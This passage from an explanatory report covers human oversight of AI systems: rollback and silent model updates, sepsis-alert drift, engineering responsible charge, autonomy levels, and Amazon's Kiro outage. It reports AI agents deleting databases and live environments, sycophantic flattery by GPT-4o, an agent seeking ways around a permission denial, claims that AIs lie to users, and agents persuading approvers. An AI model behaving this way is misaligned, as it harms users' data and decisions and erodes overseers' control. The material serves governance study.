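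The legal power to stop a system does not change this calculation. The employer could change it by judging each pause on what the reviewer knew at the time and by allowing for delays in the schedule so they don't count against the reviewer's work. If rejecting an output requires a written report, approving a doubtful one should too. The employer can also check its records for cases where a reviewer stopped something valuable and management supported the decision. If it finds none in several years of records, reviewers may reasonably doubt that they have the authority to stop anything.

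Uber's operators could easily take the wheel, but staying alert for hours was hard, and they had little immediate reason to do so as long as the car drove well and nobody was watching them. The company could dismiss operators for using a phone, and had dismissed nine, but it checked the recordings so rarely that operators could expect not to be caught. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car. It also installed cameras that alert operators within seconds if they look away from the road and send a report to a supervisor.

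## Can the people responsible adjust, retrain or roll back the system?

In Tempe, Vasquez could at best have braked in time to save one person, but Uber could change how all its test cars behaved because it had built the driving system itself. Anyone who answers for an AI system needs this system-level control, as do the safety staff in the systemic layer of oversight. Most organisations get their AI from someone else, so how far they can correct it depends on what the supplier lets them change.

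### What each means of control requires

Overriding a single output requires the least. The reviewer only needs a way to do it before anyone acts on the output.

Changing the settings or instructions affects every later output. A hospital can lower the score at which an alert goes off, and a software company can remove an agent's permission to delete data. These changes can take minutes because they leave the model itself unchanged. But whoever makes them needs access to the configuration and a set of test cases, since an instruction that fixes one fault may cause another.

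Version pinning keeps a service on one named model version until the user decides to change it. The supplier has to keep that version running and never give its name to a different model. Pinning doesn't correct faults the version already has.

A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. This is possible only if someone has stored that version's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), along with the instructions, settings and surrounding software that worked with them. If other programs have since been changed to use the new version's output, they may not accept the old version's. Rehearsing a rollback helps a team find these problems before an emergency.

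Retraining changes the model's weights by training it on further examples. It requires access to the weights, or to a service from the supplier that adjusts them. It also requires computing power, examples with reliable answers, and separate examples for testing the result.

Switching a system off may take one click, but the organisation then has to do the work some other way. If an AI sorts 1,000 insurance claims a day, the insurer needs to know how many its staff could sort by hand tomorrow, which claims they should take first, and whether they still remember how. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill applies here too, because staff who never practise the manual fallback may not be able to carry it out.

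The right remedy depends on what went wrong. If a supplier's update made the hospital's head-scan tool miss small bleeds, rolling it back would be the quickest fix. But in the earlier example, the tool became less accurate because the hospital had changed how it took scans, a kind of problem engineers call drift. An older version trained on the same kind of images as the current one would probably miss the bleeds too, so the hospital would have to recalibrate or retrain the tool, or stop using it on the new scans.

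### Restoring a model does not undo its actions

After Grigorev's coding agent deleted his database, rolling the agent back to an earlier version would not have restored the data, which he could recover only from a copy.

Suppose a lender handles 400 loan applications a day, and an update makes its AI wrongly refuse 3 per cent of them. After ten days someone notices, and the lender rolls the model back. This stops further wrong refusals, but about 120 people have already received one. To find them, the lender has to run all 4,000 applications through the old version and have someone examine the cases where the two versions disagree. It can do this only if it kept the applications and recorded which version decided each one. Some of those 120 people will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the lender can compensate them but can't restore the choice they would have had if it had approved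 them.

An organisation needs one plan for restoring the model and another for repairing its effects. The second plan matters more with agents that take irreversible actions, because restoring the model may not repair any of those effects.

### Who holds the controls

An organisation that builds its own model can use every means of control if it has kept the necessary files and staff. It has almost as much control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, if it runs the model on its own computers. It has less control over a hosted model, where it sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. It often has the least control over an AI function inside a larger product, such as a risk score in a hospital's records software. The table shows the usual position, though contracts vary.

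| Means of control | Built in-house | Open-weight model run locally | Hosted model | Function in a vendor's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, if the product allows it |
| Change settings or instructions | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer for its own instructions, provider for its filters and hidden instructions | Vendor, with some options for the deployer |
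| Pin a version | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, until the provider retires the version | Usually the vendor |
| Roll back | Deployer, if it stored the old version | Deployer, if it stored the old version | Provider, or the deployer while the old version is still on offer | Usually the vendor |
| Retrain | Deployer | Deployer, if it has the data and skills | Provider, sometimes the deployer through a tuning service | Vendor, sometimes the deployer within set limits |
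| Switch off and work without it | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer for its own use, provider for everyone | Deployer, if it can turn the function off separately |

An organization may have the right to change an AI system but lack the ability to do so. A small company, for example, can download an open-weight model and have nobody who knows how to retrain it. A vendor may also depend on a supplier. If a records company builds its note-writing tool on another firm's hosted model, it can't give a hospital last year's version of the tool once that firm has retired the model it used.

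### Models that change under the same name

A deployer can stay on a fixed version of a hosted model only if the version's name keeps referring to the same system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies that provide their own models disclose about changes after release. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects the behaviour users see and is not publicly disclosed. The provider may have changed the model's weights, a safety filter, the hidden instructions, or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

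All nine providers offered model identifiers with a date or version number, and five documented how to pin a fixed version. Many customers use an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. Only two of the nine published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. It published notes about these updates, but a customer who used that name and didn't read the notes would have been moved through a series of models without choosing any of them.

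A fixed model version can also behave differently if the provider changes the system around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. In one, routing errors affected up to 16 per cent of requests. Customers saw no change in the interface, and pinning the model's name would not have protected them.

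Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version, and the date can depend on where the customer buys it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. A company that needs a version for years should find out when each supplier will withdraw it, and test a replacement before then.

None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the provider's published safety tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a version with a date in its name. The report does not identify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version it had tested, but customers still had to trust that they were getting the same one.

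Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, so this doesn't mean that providers neglect safety testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that better identification of model versions is technically possible. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes whenever the contents do. One person scored all the providers, though a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores cover only public information, and a large customer may have negotiated better assurances in a private contract.

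Abraham and Bucknall would require providers to log changes to components such as filters, hidden instructions and routing, update their documentation when behaviour shifts measurably, and repeat their safety tests after a large change in capability. The logs would help deployers most, by showing them where to look when a system starts to behave differently. Outsiders would still need permission to check. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or plausibly could.

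### Testing an update before relying on it

Until providers disclose more, deployers can test for the changes that matter to them. Chishti and colleagues propose that a deployer write a "production contract", a list of measurable things the model must do. The deployer then groups its test cases by risk, runs each several times, and checks each group's results against the contract. If any group falls short, a "compatibility gate" blocks the new version until someone has reviewed it. The deployer can then rewrite its instructions, change its workflow or switch to a fallback.

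Their example is an assistant that writes code for business systems. The contract might require more than 95 per cent of the assistant's database code to pass the tests, all its structured data to follow the required format, and none of its code to fail a security check. Each requirement has its own gate, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a new version passes 81 of 90 general tests, up from 72, but only six of ten billing tests, down from ten. Its overall score still rises from 82 to 87 per cent.

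Chishti and colleagues tried the method with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions remained stable across models, but tasks that required structured data often went wrong. One model wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and another wrapped its answer in extra data. A person might hardly notice the extra data, but it could break a program that requires an exact format.

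Chishti and colleagues also found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that the provider had changed something without notice. This is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and their own repeated runs varied. Telling a real change from chance takes many runs. Even a gate that requires at least 95 passes in 100 independent runs will wrongly block a model with a true pass rate of 97 per cent about 8 per cent of the time, and let through a model whose true rate has fallen to 92 per cent about 18 per cent of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet has a principled way to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of what a system does.

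A deployer can test and reject a new version before using it only if it controls when to switch. If the provider changes a hosted model without notice, the deployer will already be using the changed model when it next runs its tests. Testing more often helps it find the change sooner, but it can then protect itself only if it has an alternative, such as a second supplier, an open-weight model or people who can do the work.

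### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The release began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which was quicker than a rollback and reduced much of the harm, but not all of it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to avoid causing new problems.

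A user who noticed the flattery could disregard an answer, ask for a blunter one or stop using ChatGPT, but only OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a user who found the chatbot strangely agreeable had little reason to suspect a new version. The rollback did not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

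Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. The testers lacked the authority to stop the release. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and committed to blocking releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

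### A sepsis alert that starts to miss patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, the country's leading supplier of electronic health records. The alert's history shows how much it matters who can change a model.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 as a formula with fixed weights. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an outside evaluation in which that version caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and only 12 per cent of its alerts were right. Researchers often judge such models by how often they give a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. On this measure, random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model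 would get 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of Epic's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

One weakness of Epic's sepsis model was that it used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert could partly repeat what the doctor knew. In one study, the model's performance score fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. A hospital could change the alert threshold, but this would only trade missed cases against false alarms, so Epic had to choose better inputs.

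In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers set each version to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. The setting needed for this ranged from 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases.

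Now suppose a hospital uses a locally trained sepsis alert. The hospital treats 10,000 patients a month, and 300 of them develop sepsis. The alert catches 180 of these cases and gives 485 false alarms. Then the laboratory changes how it reports a blood test, and one of the model's inputs goes blank. The alert now catches only 135 cases, so 45 more patients a month get no warning.

A nurse can dismiss a false alarm, call a doctor to a patient who looks ill even though no alert has sounded, and report the missed case. But a missing alert gives her nothing to react to, and since the alert has always missed four cases in ten, one more miss won't seem unusual.

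The hospital's data team can see the pattern by comparing alerts with later diagnoses. With 300 cases a month, a fall in the hit rate from 60 to 45 per cent would be obvious after one month. A small hospital with 20 cases a month would need about four months to have a good chance of recognising it. The comparison can also overstate the alerts' accuracy. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, as researchers commonly do. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert appear correct.

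Once the team has found the problem, it should repair the missing input. Until then, it could lower the alert's threshold to catch 180 patients again. But under the simple bell-curve model of detection, false alarms would roughly double to about 1,000 a month, and nurses might start ignoring the alert. The team could also switch the alert off and have nurses screen patients by hand, if the hospital has the staff and a procedure for it.

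Retraining is a much bigger job. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own hospital visits. Dutta and colleagues had to match each of the model's inputs to the group's own records, while Epic decided which inputs to use and how the training would work. They then ran the model silently for almost six months, scoring patients without showing the scores to clinicians, and found no drift when they checked its accuracy each week. A silent test is easiest to arrange before anyone relies on the system. The hospitals in the other study couldn't run both versions silently side by side because their staff already depended on the alerts.

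The vendor can change the parts of the model that the hospital can't. It can also ask whether other customers have the same blank input, and it may see a problem sooner by pooling results from many small hospitals. If the fault is in its own software, one correction can fix it for every customer.

The regulator acts on the product, not on individual patients. In the United States, the regulator would be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the alert counts as a medical device. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* explains that under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software is no longer a device merely because it supports a time-critical decision. But according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a single recommendation remains a focus of FDA oversight if it predicts a time-critical event. CITI Program, a training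 organisation, lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the functions that the FDA still treats as devices. Whether a particular alert counts as a device will therefore depend on its design.

### Changes a regulator approves in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices often need the FDA's permission before making a significant change. This protects patients from untested updates but can delay a correction. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can get permission in advance for planned changes to AI software. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of such a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, its methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

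*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require an application. For example, a plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on recent patients if the new version catches at least as many cases with no more false alarms. It would probably not allow use on children if the manufacturer had tested the alert only on adults.

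These plans let a manufacturer correct drift sooner. They don't by themselves allow a hospital to refuse an update or return to the previous version, so a hospital that wants either option should ask for it in its contract. It should also ask for notice of each change, because its patients may differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

### How much control hospitals have in practice

In 2024, 80 per cent of American hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their records software, according to a survey analysis by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. About half used models they had developed themselves. In a survey the following year, the share using their records vendor's predictive models was 74 per cent, while 68 per cent used another company's and 55 per cent their own (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative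 AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The two surveys defined predictive AI slightly differently, so the share using their records vendor's models may not really have fallen.

The figure for self-developed models probably overstates hospitals' control. Richwine and colleagues think most hospitals that reported developing their own AI had modified commercial products, for example by writing their own instructions. A hospital that did this can change its instructions, but it can't retrain or roll back the underlying model unless the supplier allows it.

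ONC found that 82 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, but only 71 per cent had evaluated most or all of them. After introducing the models, 79 per cent had monitored at least some, but only 58 per cent had monitored most or all. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey in which 93 per cent of health systems used AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. Without one, a hospital may have to test a new threshold or version on its patients.

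Responsibility is also spread widely. In 74 per cent of the hospitals in ONC's analysis, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and in a quarter of them, four were. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but the hospital still has to decide which of them can switch a model off, including outside working hours.

### When central control is safer

More local control doesn't always make a system safer. The results from Epic's second version don't establish that hospitals should retrain their models. Epic changed the type of model and the training method at the same time, and every hospital system in the comparison had trained the new version on its own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how well it would have worked without local training. There is better evidence for local testing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally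 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models were generally less accurate in outside evaluations than in the company's own.

A small hospital may not have enough data to retrain a model well. One with 5,000 visits a year would need 50 years to collect as many as Mass General Brigham used, and by then its earliest records would be too outdated to be useful. The hospital's records may also omit sepsis cases that the alert missed, if nobody tested or treated those patients for infection. A model retrained on those records would learn that similar patients don't have sepsis, and would be more likely to miss them.

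Experts with plenty of data can make a model worse too. OpenAI thinks its GPT-4o update became sycophantic partly because a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If hundreds of deployers each retrained their own copy, there would be many more chances to make such a mistake, usually with fewer people to notice it.

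A central correction also reaches customers who would never have made it themselves. OpenAI returned all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic to the earlier version in about a day. By contrast, Epic's customers could keep its first sepsis model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, nearly three years after the company released a better one. Some may have had good reasons, such as the work of local training, but their patients still had the less accurate alert.

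The same central control had also delivered the faulty update to ChatGPT's users. For a hospital alert, a sensible division of work would have the vendor prepare each update and the hospital test it silently before adopting it. The old version would remain available for some months afterwards. The vendor could set a deadline for hospitals to adopt urgent safety corrections. The hospital would keep the right to switch the alert off at any time, and would practise working without it.

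## When should an AI system be treated as a tool and when as an agent?

A sepsis alert only scores patients, so a hospital can work out in advance how it might fail. A coding agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, some of which its user may not expect. Arguments over whether an AI system is "just a tool" or an agent often mix up who is responsible for the result with what kind of supervision the system needs. Users may be responsible for damage the agent does, just as they would be with a tool, but the agent also needs limits on what it can do as it works.

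### Responsible charge

The best case for calling AI a tool comes from licensing rules for engineers. An American engineer who seals bridge plans takes professional responsibility for them, and state rules forbid engineers to seal work unless they were in "responsible charge" of it. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template from the national council of licensing boards, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision". The template has no legal force until a state adopts it, but states have similar rules. NCBELS (2024), North Carolina's licensing board, quotes a rule against sealing any plan that the engineer did not directly control and personally supervise. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer must also have made the technical decisions in the design and is legally responsible for the work.

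Boards wrote some of these rules to stop a practice much like the cosmetic checks that critics find in AI oversight. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects (2025) calls it "plan stamping", where a licensee arrives at the end of a project only to add a seal. Nebraska therefore requires licensees to have and use the authority to change or reject work in progress. The National Society of Professional Engineers likewise expects the engineer to be involved "from conception to completion" (*Responsible Charge*, 2017).

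When engineers in Texas asked how these duties apply to AI, their board decided it needed no new rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) describes AI software as "a tool" that engineers may use if they review its output. They remain responsible for whatever they seal, and should not use AI for projects beyond their competence. In 2025, NCEES adopted a similar position, which also asks engineers to check AI outputs independently. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes this position on to licensees, though Idaho has not made it law.

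### The engineer who barely checked the drawings

NSPE's ethics board applied these principles to an environmental engineer's work in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The engineer's usual reviewer had retired, so the engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a client's site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had some misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

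The ethics board decided that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer was wrong to seal them without keeping responsible charge of the tool and its output. The board also criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into the AI software without permission while working on the report, and for leaving out technical citations.

The board asks whether AI is simply a new tool or "something more", and its answer depends on the issue. For disclosure, it treats AI like other design software, which engineers have no general duty to mention to clients. For supervision, it compares AI to an intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. The engineer is responsible for the work under both comparisons. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board,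 also combines the two comparisons in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), where she likens AI to a chainsaw that needs a guard and uses the slogan "supervise your intern, monitor your AI".

Most programmers have no engineering licence to lose if they approve an agent's code without reading it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) argues in a position statement that people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would be a big change for software companies, because a programmer who first sees an agent's code once it is finished is doing something close to plan stamping, where an engineer seals plans prepared without their supervision.

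### California's rule against blaming the AI

Under the State of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that it "autonomously caused the harm". The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, created this rule, and the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's definition of AI covers systems with different levels of autonomy, so a company can't avoid the rule by showing that its agent was unusually independent.

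Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the rule does not make them liable for everything their AI does. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent cancels an urgent appointment and the patient's condition gets worse. Neither the clinic nor the agent's developer could argue that the agent was to blame because it acted by itself. But the clinic could argue that the patient would have got worse anyway, and the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation.

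The second argument could make autonomy relevant to the case again, since an agent that chooses its own steps will sometimes choose one its developer never imagined. The patient's lawyer would presumably reply that anyone who sells such an agent can foresee that some of its choices will be bad. A court would have to decide whether the developer needed to foresee this particular mistake or only mistakes of this general kind.

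Under California's AB 316, a company can no longer use its AI agent's autonomy as a defence. The law doesn't settle which person or company should pay, and the company can still blame the engineer who was using the agent. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as its opponents.

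### One repair at five levels of autonomy

Supervision depends on what the user still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Suppose a programmer uses an agent to fix a fault that makes an online shop sometimes charge customers twice, and to repay those customers.

| Level and user's role | How the repair proceeds | What the programmer can do |
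|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The programmer plans the work and looks for the fault. The agent suggests code or searches files on request. | Control every step |
| 2. Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work. The agent writes tests while the programmer changes the payment code. | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads. It asks whether customers would prefer a refund or a credit, and revises its plan after the answer. | Pause the agent, comment and request changes |
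| 4. Approver | The agent finds and fixes the fault. It stops only if it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval, such as releasing the fix. | Approve or reject, and supply what is missing |
| 5. Observer | The agent releases the fix and pays the refunds. If one method fails, it tries another. | Read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

The same model could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult the programmer before each action. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can move money has more agency than one that can only use a calculator, even if it constantly asks for permission.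 The calculator agent may run unattended for weeks and do little harm. The shop can therefore make its agent safer by involving the programmer more or by removing the agent's access to refunds.

Level four, which looks like a sensible compromise, depends on the approval step that did so badly in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may rubber-stamp requests, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. It might ask before releasing the fix but treat 5,000 refunds as routine. The programmer can require approval for refunds, but only if they think of it before the work starts.

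At level five, the agent no longer asks even for approval. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and cite researchers who argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. But they see a case for careful development if the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world, or if human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

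An agent's risk depends on more than its level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones, which is reasonable if all else is equal. But a level-five agent repairing a disposable copy of the shop can do less damage than a level-three agent with access to real customers' money. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that a level-four agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level-five agent that does it alone.

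On other scales, the same numbers mean something else. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) starts with systems that carry out a single automated task and ends with systems that perform all tasks without oversight. A spam filter that runs all year without human involvement would be near the bottom of this scale but near the top of Feng's. A buyer who hears that a product is "level two" should ask which scale the seller means.

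The five levels also show how demanding responsible charge is. A licensed engineer could probably remain in responsible charge at levels one and two, and perhaps at level three if they set the constraints and helped make the main decisions. At level four, the agent would make most of the design decisions before the engineer approved the result, which sounds like plan stamping. Boards that call AI a tool have therefore also limited how much freedom engineers can give it, at least for work the engineers intend to seal.

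### Whether limits on a tool are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want people to think of AI as technology they can control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both were transformative. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species". On this view, engineers and institutions are responsible for control, and can limit a system's access, monitor it and prepare for its failures without first determining its goals.

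Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) develop the institutional side of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by people and organisations than by what AI can do. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend) is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. For a company with a coding agent, resilience would include backups the agent can't reach, so that the business survives even if the agent does the wrong thing and nobody notices.

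Others think the comparison with ordinary technology hides what is new about AI. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says a human operator understands the environment and knows what not to do, while an AI will "use whatever resources it has access to" to achieve its goal. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in Prospect, describes AIs that seem to lie to their users even though neither their instructions nor their training goals called for it. If he is right, a supervisor can't rely on an agent's own account of what it is doing.

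You can accept Ellis's point without deciding whether an agent has intentions. A chainsaw guard protects people because the saw won't look for a way around it, but an agent may look for a way around a restriction, as Amazon's Eric Brandwine found when he told one it lacked permission to delete a database.

Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reasonably reply that institutions already know how to control actors. A bank gives its clerks spending limits, requires a second person to approve large transfers and keeps records that the clerks can't alter. The bank doesn't need to know what the clerks are thinking, and the same measures work on software. The two sides therefore agree on many practical safeguards. They disagree more about whether these safeguards will still hold against systems much better than people at getting around them.

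### Kiro and the deleted environment

Amazon's outages show what happens when people confuse the two questions. In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

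Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting its cloud service. Gizmodo quotes a shorter version of Amazon's defence, "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and replies that an AI agent made this error, even though a person could have made it too.

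An AI system can be both a tool and an agent. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, which relays the Financial Times, says that Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, so it could delete the environment without the usual approval from several people. If that is right, either correct permissions or an agent that chose a gentler repair would have prevented the outage.

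"User error" is a reasonable answer to who is responsible, because a person or company has to answer for what Kiro did. It is much less useful for deciding how to supervise Kiro, because a person could make the same mistake but not necessarily as often. Suppose engineers use a badly configured role for 200 tasks a month and wrongly delete a live environment once in 20,000 tasks, which would cause an outage about once every eight years. If agents use the same role for 2,000 tasks a month and make this mistake once in 2,000, they will cause an outage every month on average. The permissions are equally wrong in both cases, but the company has much more reason to find and correct them before agents start using the role.

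Each description of the December outage suggests a different remedy:

| Description | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer had too much access | Narrow the role and review who gets access to live systems | An agent may choose a drastic step within its permitted access |
| An agent chose a drastic step | Give agents their own identity with no power to delete live systems | An engineer may delete the environment by hand |
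| Nobody checked the agent's choice | Require a second person to approve any deletion, whoever proposes it | The second person may approve it without understanding it |

Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. A reviewer is more likely to stop a deletion if they have to approve the deletion itself, because a reviewer who approves only an engineer's access to a live system may not know that the engineer will hand the work to an agent.

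### The reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, which Amazon attributed to an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times then reported on a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" that affected many systems or customers and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In it, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of the note, and someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

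Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports the company's more specific statement that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* nonetheless presents the sign-off requirement as fact, as did Wharton's account. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon dropped or never enforced, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

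Amazon also disputes the cause, saying that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve a tool, Amazon says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is correct, the AI was working at about level one, where it advises and a person acts, while Kiro in December was at level four or five. The two incidents need different remedies, even though Amazon is responsible for both.

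A senior engineer reviewing the change in the wiki incident would have caught the error only if they knew the advice was out of date. It would help more if the tool showed the source and date of its advice, and if one engineer's mistake could not spread so far. Amazon acknowledges that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have, and says it has updated its internal guidance. In the Kiro incident, a sign-off could have helped only if the senior engineer had seen the proposed deletion before the agent deleted the environment.

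Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, though it disputes that job cuts led to more outages. Quinn also complains that Amazon credits AI for successes and blames human error for failures. Amazon is right that Kiro can't take responsibility. Brandwine's model would hold the engineer who set Kiro to work responsible, but the responsible people could also include whoever configured the role, the managers who encouraged engineers to use Kiro, and the team that built it.

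### Criteria for deciding how to supervise

To decide whether to supervise an AI system as a tool or as an agent, a company can start by asking whether the system chooses steps that nobody specified. If someone could list in advance every kind of action it will take, the company can supervise it as a tool. The sepsis alert meets this condition, and so does a program that suggests the next line of code. An agent told to correct double charges does not, because it might edit the payment code, change the database or replace the server. In either case, a person or organisation should answer for the result.

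Tools can still be dangerous and hard to supervise. The 737 MAX software followed rules Boeing had written, but pilots who didn't know about it could not predict what it would do. Four further criteria therefore apply to both tools and agents: whether people can predict, limit, observe and undo the system's actions.

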